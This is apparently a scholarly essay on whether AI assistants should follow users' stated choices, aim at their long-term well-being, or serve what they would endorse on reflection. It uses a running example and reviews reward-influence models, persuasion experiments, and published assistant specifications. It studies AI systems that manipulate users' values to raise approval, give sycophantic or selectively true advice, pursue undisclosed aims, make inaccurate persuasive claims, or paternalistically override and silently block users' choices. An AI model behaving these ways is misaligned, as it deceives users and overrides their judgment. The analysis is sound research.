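| Steers her towards friendship | 2 | 9 |

If the assistant helps her, her values stay the same and she later rates her life 8. If it steers her, her values change and she later rates her life 9. A system that maximises later approval will therefore steer her, even though she would rate that life 2 by her present values. The 9 does not show that she is better off, because she is using a different standard.

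The reward also does not depend on friendship being good. If the assistant could instead make Vera content to spend every evening talking to it, and she later gave that life a 10, the reward would favour that.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) gave this problem a general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard mathematical model for training such systems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores what happens. The system looks for the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected total score.

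Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores his first exposure to them at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores further exposure at +100. No policy is best by both sets of values, and the mathematics does not determine which set should count.

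The designer therefore has to decide whose values to use for scoring. Suppose Vera's new values take effect after one year of steering, and the developer adds up her scores over *n* years.

| Values that score each year | Total if it helps | Total if it steers | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 8*n* | 2*n* | Helping |
| Those she has that year | 8*n* | 2 + 9(*n* − 1) | Steering, if *n* is more than 7 |
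| Those she has at the end | 8*n* | 9*n* | Steering |

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the middle row for a class of cases with two possible sets of values. If the long-run average score after influence is higher than any the system could achieve without it, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to influence the person. They compare this row to recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time. They think ordinary training of chatbots on human ratings is closer to the last row, because people rate a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Shortening the horizon does not reliably remove the incentive, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately.

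Scoring by Vera's initial values could trap her in them, even though it seems to protect her. If she began to miss people at 55, the system would still score her life by what she wanted at 48, and it might get a higher score by talking her out of the change. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Scoring by initial values can also favor a life that the person would hate. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to dislike being one.

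They compared eight ways of choosing the scorer and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious permits a policy only if every set of values the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Suppose Vera would manage her solitude less well without help, and that this outcome scores 6 by her present values and 3 by the values she would have after steering. The rule forbids steering, because her present values score it 2, which is less than 6. But it also forbids helping, because the values she would have after steering score help at 1, which is less than 3. The assistant would have to leave Vera without help because of values she could come to have but doesn't hold now.

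The endorsement constraint avoids that result because it depends on what Vera actually thinks. But it also depends on how she came to think it, which the scores leave out. The same scores could describe an assistant that wore her down or a friend who helped her see what she was missing. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob seem welcome. Dworkin tries to distinguish such cases by setting conditions on how people change their minds, but a system that receives only the final score has no reason to respect those conditions.

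### What later work has added

Later approval is still a good guide in some cases. *RLHS* (2025) compares a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that takes account of what happened next. When a shopper asked for a television that could play 3D films, the first model falsely said that the cheapest set could. The second said that the listing did not specify this, and recommended the cheapest set that had the feature. Hindsight helps here because buying a television does not change what the shopper wants from one. It would also help Vera find out that the cottage was damp, but it could not correct for a change in her values that the assistant had caused.

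Ratings from real users point to the same limit. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received more approval than average. When there was evidence that distortion had occurred, approval fell well below average for value judgments and actions but stayed high for beliefs. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later said things like "it wasn't me". This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people can notice when they have acted on values that are not their own. But regret was one of the signs used to identify such harm, so the study may have missed people who had come to agree completely with what the AI told them.

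*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences and may ignore illegitimate ones, but that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers regulate how a system affects people's preferences over time, not just how well it satisfies them. They want people to endorse any changes on reflection, and they want limits on the system's influence. They also distinguish passing wants from goals, commitments and basic values. A developer could use that distinction to let an assistant influence Vera's taste in novels more freely than her view of friendship. But the proposal still needs an account of reflective endorsement, which Dworkin and his critics disagree about.

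Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine the danger of lock-in with a mathematical model of people and their personal assistants. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values, and her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture. Suppose Vera's wish for company has risen from 0 to 1, but the assistant still estimates it at 0. If α is 0.2, the assistant's influence pulls it back down to 0.8. The smaller λ is, the longer the assistant keeps treating her as if she still had her old values.

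Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants can stop people from adapting to changed circumstances by holding too firmly to their past values, and that assistants should be more flexible. The backward pull is built into their model, so the simulations do not show how strong it is in real life. The model also measures how well people do by how closely their values fit their social environment. That may suit questions about whole societies, but it is a poor way to judge Vera's choice, because the fact that others live differently is no evidence that she has made a mistake.

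## Whether AI assistants should aim at users' long-term good

Developers need a general policy for cases like Vera's, in which an assistant predicts that what a user asks for is not best for her. They could train assistants to improve users' long-term well-being, to do what users ask and give frank information when users want it, or to serve what users would endorse after reflection. An assistant could follow any of these policies and still refuse requests that would harm other people, so the disagreement is about cases where only the user's good is at stake.

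### Training for long-term well-being

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works for code, which people can judge at once, but not for advice about relationships or hard decisions, where the answer someone wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable the first time. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, the user may put off facing the truth, but someone rating each response separately would see nothing wrong.

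Anderson and colleagues do not want to replace ordinary assistants. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, which they would measure by outcomes such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals and more accurate beliefs. They describe three sources of training data, which differ greatly in cost:

- The cheapest is to score single responses for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, or comforting her without agreeing with her.
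- A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and to reward the assistant according to the prediction.
- The most expensive is to follow people over time and favour the kinds of conversation that left them with less regret or greater clarity.

They define well-being broadly, as how well a person functions and how her life goes over the longer term, without committing to any one philosophical theory. But a developer has to measure something, and the choice of measure can determine whose account of the good the assistant uses. Anderson and colleagues suggest two established questionnaires for evaluating such a mode. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their lives by their own standards, while the PERMA Profiler measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment.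 In her cottage, Vera might score very well on the first and badly on the relationships part of the second. Training an assistant on the first would therefore give it a reason to help her move, and training it on the second would give it a reason to talk her out of moving. Measuring regret avoids a fixed list of goods, but an assistant can also reduce regret by changing the standards people use to judge their lives.

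Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by giving users control. The user chooses the assistant's role: a concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. The coach must briefly explain its objections in terms of her own goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it or switch to another role. They concede that some paternalism remains, because default settings and labels can still steer people.

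Consent is a good answer to much of the worry about paternalism. A woman who has asked for a coach has consented to criticism of her plans, so the coach is not being paternalistic when it criticises them. This answer fits the comparison with mentors and therapists better than the comparison with a parent who refuses a child sweets. People do trust mentors and therapists because these advisers will say unwelcome things, and an adult can ignore a mentor, but the child has not consented to anything.

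The right to overrule the coach creates a different problem. Suppose a man who thinks gambling is ruining his life tells his coach at noon to keep him off betting sites, then overrules the coach at two in the morning. The endorsement constraint favours the noon instruction, because it came from his judgment about what is valuable, while the override came from a craving. The coach would do him more good by holding him to that instruction, but then he could no longer overrule the coach at will. As one compromise, he could agree in advance that any override takes effect the next morning. He would keep the final say but would have to use it when he was thinking clearly.

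Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader research programme in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They compare AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness and only later began to study what makes lives go well. An assistant can follow every safety rule and still flatter people or waste their time, so the researchers want developers to make human flourishing a target throughout training, from data selection to the final evaluations. In the research they draw on, flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, in a mixture that varies between people and cultures.

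Laukkonen and colleagues warn that aiming at users' long-term good could turn into paternalism if developers hid their own values in a system and described the resulting nudges as benevolent. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. Under their proposal, users who want an assistant that simply follows instructions could have one. They also want many communities and institutions to oversee these systems, so that no single company decides what flourishing is.

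If users really set the goals, this policy largely satisfies the endorsement constraint, but the list of goods then has much less influence than one would expect from the word "flourishing". Close relationships are on the list, and Vera rejects them for herself. If the assistant defers to her, it serves her considered view of a good life, which is the policy of serving what users would endorse. Following the list instead would mean steering her towards friendships she sees no value in.

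Agreeing to guidance is also different from endorsing where it leads. Vera might switch on a well-being mode because she wants to sleep better, without knowing that its designers count solitude as a loss of well-being. Anderson and colleagues would require providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, but this would help Vera only if the disclosure were specific enough to mention friendship.

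### Doing what users ask

A developer could avoid these difficulties by training assistants to serve people's stated choices. Vera can check whether an assistant found her a cottage. If it overruled her for her long-term good, neither she nor the developer could easily check whether its prediction was correct. Serving stated choices also limits the damage from any one mistake about how to live. People make many such mistakes, but different ones, while a company that trains a mistaken theory of well-being into its assistant makes the same mistake with every user. Anderson and colleagues describe a more practical argument, that most people can use an assistant that gives them what they immediately want, while one that pursues their well-being may seem intrusive or preachy. They find this argument credible but do not accept it as a reason against offering the second kind of assistant as an optional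 mode.

Under this policy, an assistant must be frank as well as obedient, so it could carry out every request perfectly and still fall short. If Vera asks whether people who move somewhere remote in middle age tend to regret it, the assistant should tell her what the evidence shows, even if she will not like it. It would not also correct for what its designers regard as biases, as Sunstein's choice engines do. Training on approval does not reliably produce even this much frankness. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that language models endorse users' questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do.

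An assistant that does what users ask imposes nothing on them, so the endorsement constraint gives no reason to object to it as paternalistic. But the constraint also implies that this policy will often do people little good, because they ask for things they see no value in, as a smoker may when he asks where to buy cigarettes at midnight. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of systems that learn only from preferences, because records of what people choose mix their values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. For example, the data don't show whether someone who puts work before family is ambitious or afraid of her boss.

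Someone who defends following people's stated choices can reply that people have a right to make bad decisions, but that is a claim about personal sovereignty, not about what benefits them.

Giving information only on request is harder to defend. Suppose the father who wrongly believes that his daughter stole from him asks an assistant to help him write a letter breaking off contact. The assistant has just sorted his bank statements and can see that a neighbour took the money. Telling him would not override any of his values, and he would obviously want to know. The best version of this policy would let the assistant volunteer such facts and then write the letter if he still wanted it. But the assistant would then be predicting what he would want to know, which is already a small step towards serving what he would endorse on reflection.

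### Serving what users would endorse

Edelman and colleagues propose "value-stewardship agents", assistants that distinguish a user's passing wants from the lasting values she "would endorse upon reflection". The proposal is part of what they call full-stack alignment, which means bringing both AI systems and the institutions around them into line with what people value. If a user says she wants to live healthily, such an assistant would find out what she cares about in being healthy, which might be enjoying a long walk, rather than start by optimising her blood tests.

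Edelman and colleagues think developers need a more structured way of representing values than preference rankings or written principles. A ranking does not record why someone prefers one thing to another, and a principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant could help him pass by giving them or help him learn by refusing. Edelman and colleagues favour "thick models of value", which record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them. They compare these models to a grammar because the models restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should have.

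One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, and leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else. Some participants first said, citing the Bible, that the girl should not have an abortion. After reflection, they said they would look for ways to put her in touch with mentors with more life experience, or to help her connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

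This method suits the endorsement constraint because people state their values themselves and can inspect the record afterwards. But the interview may have done more than uncover what these participants valued. For some believers, obedience to scripture is itself the value, and a method designed to look behind religious and political slogans may replace it with something more agreeable to people who do not share their faith. The interviewer is also a chatbot, and in *Deflecting the Value Compass* a chatbot that argued for nothing still temporarily shifted the priorities people reported. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

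Another proposal is to give companies legal and design obligations towards their users. A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must act in the interests of a person who depends on their expertise. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational assistants should meet a similar standard, because companies design them to seem like attentive and knowledgeable advisers. If the obligations fell on companies rather than on the software, a company that had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when its assistant advised someone about a loan. It also could not sell what users had confided, or prolong conversations when this would harm their mental health.

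Erickson considers the objection that a fiduciary assistant would interfere with people's freedom. It might, for example, refuse to tell someone which vape to buy because vaping is bad for him. Erickson replies that the assistant should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. It could refuse to give advice about self-harm but still give information about vaping, tobacco or gambling, with a warning. Where to draw the line would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm was, and whether it would affect anyone else.

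The duty of loyalty is the most useful part of this proposal because it prevents a company from serving itself while claiming to serve the user, but it does not define the user's interests. A perfectly loyal assistant with nothing to sell might still decide that having three close friends is in Vera's best interests. To fit the endorsement constraint, a fiduciary standard would have to define a person's best interests partly by what she judges valuable, as a good lawyer does when a client would rather keep the family house than win a larger settlement. Erickson says the agent must respect autonomy and that "best interest" may depend on a person's culture, but does not define "best interest" by the user's endorsement.

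### When a prediction replaces a judgment

Of the three policies, serving what people would endorse fits the constraint best, because it avoids both giving them things they merely crave and imposing goods they would reject. But predicting that someone would endorse something doesn't mean they have endorsed it.

The prediction can be wrong. The assistant may rely on what most people in Vera's position come to think, and she may be unlike them. Nobody can test the prediction directly unless she actually reflects. This gives developers some freedom to claim that users would, if they thought about it, want to do whatever the developers want them to do. Philosophers have similar freedom under ideal-adviser theories, but a company also has a commercial interest in the answer.

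On the constitutive view, correctly predicting that a user will endorse something is not enough to make it good for her now. Suppose the assistant is certain that Vera would see great value in friendship after a month of careful thought, and it fills her evenings with guests now. Until she sees that value, the friendships add nothing to her life in themselves. Under Xian and Mao's negative endorsement condition, they could already benefit her. A developer who acts on predicted endorsement is therefore relying on that weaker requirement rather than Dworkin's.

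An assistant could use the same prediction in several ways, some much easier to defend than others. It could use the prediction to decide what to mention. If it expects Vera to regret signing a five-year lease, it can point out the break clause and ask whether she has considered renting for a winter first. The decision then rests on her judgment rather than the prediction. The assistant could also use the prediction to act when it cannot ask her, for example when a landlord wants a reply while she is on a flight. It then has to guess, and it should prefer a reply she can later withdraw. Or it could use the prediction to overrule what she has said, which is the only one of these uses that treats the prediction as if it were her decision.

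When the user is available, asking is usually better than guessing. Suppose an assistant flags 100 messages a year that it predicts a user would decide not to send if he thought about it, and it is right 90% of the time. If it silently blocks them all, it will suppress about ten that he would have stood by, and he may never find out which. If it asks him about each one and he takes ten seconds to answer, he spends about 17 minutes a year answering, and every message he sends or drops is his own choice. He will sometimes send a message he regrets, but he will know that the assistant does what he tells it to, which he could not know if it silently blocked one message in every few hundred.

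Asking also has drawbacks. People stop reading questions that appear too often, and the way an assistant asks can push them towards an answer. Someone who has already thought hard about a decision may reasonably resent being asked to think again. Vera spent several years deciding to live alone, so her assistant has little reason to prefer a hypothetical judgment to her actual one. Predicted endorsement is most useful for people who have not yet thought about a choice, provided the assistant uses it to get them to think about that choice.

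### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how they want their assistants to behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026 and uses it in training, though it concedes that Claude's behaviour will not always match it. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Both documents combine parts of the three policies.

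In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. They also ask Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. They don't want it to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, or to be condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions.

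Under Claude's constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can provide it. If she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, doing all the work for her would not be acceptable. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

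Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, even with white lies that many people consider polite. It may refuse part of a task without giving reasons, but it must not quietly do a worse job while implying that this is its best. That would rule out burying Vera's cottages on the third page while implying that the list came from an honest search.

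The constitution does not leave the content of a good life entirely to the user. Claude is to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, rather than impose its own idea of what is good for them. Askell and Carlsmith's examples include treating "fostering isolation" as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a form of care. This is probably right for most people, and it is far less specific than a questionnaire. But it is still a view about which goods matter, and Vera has rejected one of them for herself. On the most natural reading, Claude could ask her about loneliness once and should then help her find the cottage. The constitution is therefore closest to serving stated choices on matters in people's own lives. It uses reflective endorsement to judge reliance, and its concern for flourishing comes from the well-being policy.

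OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says that the Spec defines how models should follow instructions and "respect user freedom", among other things. The October revision organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions do not settle what to do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes facilitating agency to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that standard, an assistant would be failing if it made users less able to decide without it, even if each recommendation was good.

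The revised Spec deals with predicted endorsement more explicitly than the constitution does. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she might regret it later. But OpenAI says that the model should only help her reflect, and must not act as though she had already reached the conclusion it predicts. OpenAI adds that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism or worse.

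OpenAI thus uses reflective endorsement to decide what the assistant should bring up and stated choices to decide what it should do. This is close to what the endorsement constraint recommends, because people still make the judgment themselves. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The email is an easy case because almost everyone agrees that it is worth pausing before sending one in anger. It is harder to say how often an assistant should bring up friendship again when a woman has already given her answer. A model that raised it every week would put a lot of pressure on her without ever overruling her.

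### Whether advice from AI makes people better off

An assistant's advice can improve people's lives only if they follow it and it is good for them. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested both in a randomised trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI...* (Luettgau et al., 2025). They recruited about 2,300 people in the UK. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group had a casual conversation with it. About three-quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. A few weeks later, the group that received advice had no higher well-being than the control group.

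Anderson and colleagues cite this trial as a reason to train assistants differently. The result fits their argument, but it does not show that their own proposal would work, since GPT-4o was not trained for long-term well-being. A single short conversation, with anyone, also very rarely raises a person's well-being weeks later. Some of the advice may have done good that the measures missed. For example, a man who apologises to his brother at a chatbot's suggestion may feel no happier that month but be glad for years that he did it.

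The high rate of compliance may matter more than the lack of benefit. If most people act on whatever personal advice an assistant gives them, a developer who trained it on a mistaken idea of what is good for people could make many lives worse. High compliance also weakens the distinction between serving users' stated choices and steering them, since a woman who tells her assistant that she wants to leave her job may be repeating what it suggested a few days earlier.

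Anderson and colleagues cite experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the model. These findings are a further reason not to train assistants for immediate approval, but they are not evidence for steering people towards a list of goods. An assistant that gave frank answers and then did as the user asked would avoid much of this harm.

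None of these results shows whether people endorsed the changes they made, because people can follow advice without valuing the outcome. A trial could test this by recording what participants valued beforehand and then assigning them to an ordinary assistant, one that challenged them by appealing to their own goals, or one trained to raise their scores on a well-being questionnaire. A year later, the researchers would ask whether participants valued the changes in their lives, tell them which assistant they had used and what it was trained to do, and ask again. If people in the third group had higher scores but withdrew their approval after learning how their assistant worked, it would have raised their measured well-being without the endorsement that Dworkin thought a benefit requires.

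## When persuasion by an AI leaves a person's convictions their own

Vera's assistant could also tell her openly that moving to the cottage looks like a mistake, and explain why. It might point out that people who let close friendships lapse in middle age often struggle to replace them, or that she worked worst in the winters she spent alone. If she thinks this over and changes her mind, she endorses friendship, and the endorsement constraint gives no reason to doubt that friendship benefits her. If she doesn't, she moves to the cottage, and the assistant has imposed nothing on her.

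Kymlicka's second condition even counts in favour of such arguments, since people can correct their mistakes about value only if they hear the case against what they believe. But persuasion benefits someone only if it leads to something worthwhile. If the assistant persuaded Vera to spend her life counting blades of grass, she might endorse that life and still gain nothing from it.

This defence of persuasion assumes that reasons changed the person's mind. Dworkin required people to appreciate for themselves the merits of what they come to endorse, but an AI can change someone's mind by talking to her without her appreciating the merits of her new view.

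### Reasons and recommendations

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes two ways advice changes beliefs. If a friend tells a man not to buy a mountain bike, he may drop the idea because he trusts her, which is deference. Or she may remind him that his ride to work is five flat miles on a paved road, and he then sees for himself that a mountain bike is the wrong choice.

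To find out which of these happens with AI, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people in the UK an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for an agreed $200 or to someone online for $300. Participants answered, read advice that seemed to come from a language model, and answered again. The advice always favoured the selfish option and came with sensible reasons, absurd ones (laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated), or none. Sensible reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation, while absurd reasons moved them about seven points away from the selfish option. The researchers conclude that people go along with a model's recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong.

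The test may have understated the effect of giving reasons, because most people can see the case for an extra $100 without help. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, reports that across 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations with reasoning influenced people more than unexplained ones, and about as much as social pressure from other humans. But in interviews, many of the participants who had read the reasoning described the AI as intellectually superior and free from emotional bias. They may have taken the reasoning partly as a sign that the AI was competent, which would again be deference.

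If Vera deferred in this way, she might sincerely judge that friendship is valuable without being able to say what is valuable about it. She would pass the first test of genuine endorsement, which requires only that she judge friendship valuable, but she would not meet Dworkin's requirement. The test of whether she would reconsider is inconclusive. She would probably change her mind if the assistant's advice changed, but that shows only that she responds to the assistant. Her deference might still do her good as a first step. If she invites a neighbour to dinner because the assistant recommended it and then enjoys his company, she will have her own reasons to value friendship.

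### Experiments on political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions, the nearest available proxy for convictions about how to live. The proxy is rough, because many people have thought little about a given policy and would notice no difference in their own lives if they changed their minds about it. Vera, by contrast, has thought about solitude for years and would have to live with the result of changing her mind.

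*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and a newer one by 11.8. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

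The models persuaded best when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

But when the models made more claims, the claims also tended to be less accurate. The researchers rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% were accurate under other instructions and 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive,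 because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing.

These results are hard to interpret as evidence about endorsement. The participants may have responded to the evidence, as people should, or to the amount of it, since nobody can weigh 22 claims properly in nine minutes. A high claim count would raise the ratings in either case.

### True but selective evidence

Suppose the assistant tells Vera only true things but leaves out the evidence that some people who choose solitude do well. She comes to value friendship, knows she could still live alone, and would listen to arguments for doing so. She passes most of the tests, but the one that matters here is whether she would still approve of the change if she learned how it had come about.

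Someone could test whether Vera's new conviction is her own by showing her the evidence the assistant left out. If it doesn't change her mind, the conviction seems to be her own, even if she is annoyed with the assistant. If she goes back to her old view, her approval depended on the omission. But the test can't be applied until she sees the evidence. It also doesn't determine how much an honest persuader must include. A friend who wanted Vera to stay in town would not begin by listing the attractions of the cottage, and few people would call that manipulation.

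Telling an assistant to be even-handed may not solve the problem. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* did not argue for any position, yet they briefly shifted people's priorities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved them in much the same direction, mainly towards values about getting ahead. An assistant can raise considerations on both sides and still dwell longer on some of them. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict who had shifted, so a user's impression that a conversation was fair may tell her little about whether it changed her priorities.

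### Arguments fitted to the listener

Tailoring an argument to a person can help her judge it. If Vera cares most about her work, the assistant might tell her that several translators she admires relied on friends to read their drafts. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, counts this as an advantage of personalised advisers, which can offer reasons that already matter to the user instead of defending a fixed set of beliefs.

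Suppose instead that the assistant waits until eleven o'clock on one of her worst evenings to remind her that her aunt died alone. The timing clearly fails the test of whether the method leaves her able to judge. The test is less useful for assessing the argument itself, because a fear of dying alone is both a weakness that a persuader could exploit and a real reason not to live in a remote cottage. It would help to know whether she found the argument as convincing the next morning.

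So far, experiments have found only small effects from tailoring. In the political experiments, giving the model personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, 77.7% of people followed the advice when the model had their personal details, compared with 73.6% when it did not.

Repeated use may matter more than personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some, the model remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on continued use than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed.

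None of these studies tested a model that had years of notes about a person and was told to persuade her when she was most vulnerable, and an ethics board would probably have rejected such a study. The small effects are therefore reassuring about ordinary personalisation but provide little evidence about deliberate exploitation.

### A persuader far more skilled than the listener

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved listeners 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person,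 which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

An AI can argue better than the people it persuades without doing anything wrong, as good teachers do with their pupils. It matters more whether the AI succeeds because it is right. Suppose one adviser convinces 60 out of 100 people when its conclusion is true and 10 when it is false. Being convinced by this adviser is good evidence that the conclusion is true. A more skilled adviser might convince 90 when it is right and 80 when it is wrong. Its listeners may feel that they have weighed the arguments just as carefully, but their agreement is very weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

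People were poor at detecting errors in these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* persuaded people in both directions. On a nine-point scale of how immoral an act was, it raised some ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 and lowered others from 7.5 to 7.1. The study had only 53 participants, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation for the changes.

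Vera might be willing to reconsider if she met good reasons against what the assistant had told her, but the assistant might be able to answer every objection she meets. The tests do not settle whether it is enough that she would respond to good reasons, or whether she must also have a realistic chance of finding them. She would have a better chance if the assistant made its case slowly, in writing, and gave her a week to show it to a friend or a rival assistant.

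The effects of a single conversation also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. So most of these changes would fail the test of whether approval lasts once the pressure stops. But an assistant that Vera uses every day can keep up the pressure. And if she does make friends, their company may give her reasons to keep her new opinion, whereas few people get that kind of confirmation of their views on a policy.

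Skill in changing opinions can extend to behaviour. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked to a professional fundraiser. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones but donated no differently from those who had received no advice. The obvious difference is that the first AI was told to raise money and the second was there to advise. If that explains the results, the goal a developer gives an assistant may matter more than how persuasive it can be.

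### Undisclosed aims

The participants in the moral values experiment did not know that the chatbot was trying to change their judgments. They found it as likeable and convincing as a neutral chatbot, and the researchers take this as a sign that the participants never noticed the attempt. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

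A hidden aim doesn't make an argument worse. Suppose the company behind Vera's assistant earns a commission when users join social clubs. The assistant's claims about lonely winters may still be true, and Vera can check them. Landes and colleagues likewise point out that people we have no reason to trust sometimes give us good reasons.

Knowing the aim would change how she interpreted what the assistant left out, though. If she believes the assistant is neutral and it doesn't mention people who thrive alone, she will probably assume that there is little to mention. If she knew about the commission, she could look for what was missing, as a sensible buyer asks about damp when an estate agent doesn't mention it. Hidden aims therefore do most harm when combined with selective evidence.

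Disclosure may not be enough. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites experiments with a biased AI writing assistant in which warnings did not reduce the assistant's influence. Sometimes there is also no aim to disclose, because a model may favour sociable lives due to patterns in its training data that nobody intended or has noticed. Nobody can then tell Vera how she came to change her mind, so in practice we can't test whether she would approve if she knew.

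### Persuasion the user asked for

The easiest of these cases to defend would be one where Vera asks the assistant to argue as strongly as it can against the cottage. Like someone who asks for a coach, she has consented to hearing objections, and she knows the argument will be one-sided.

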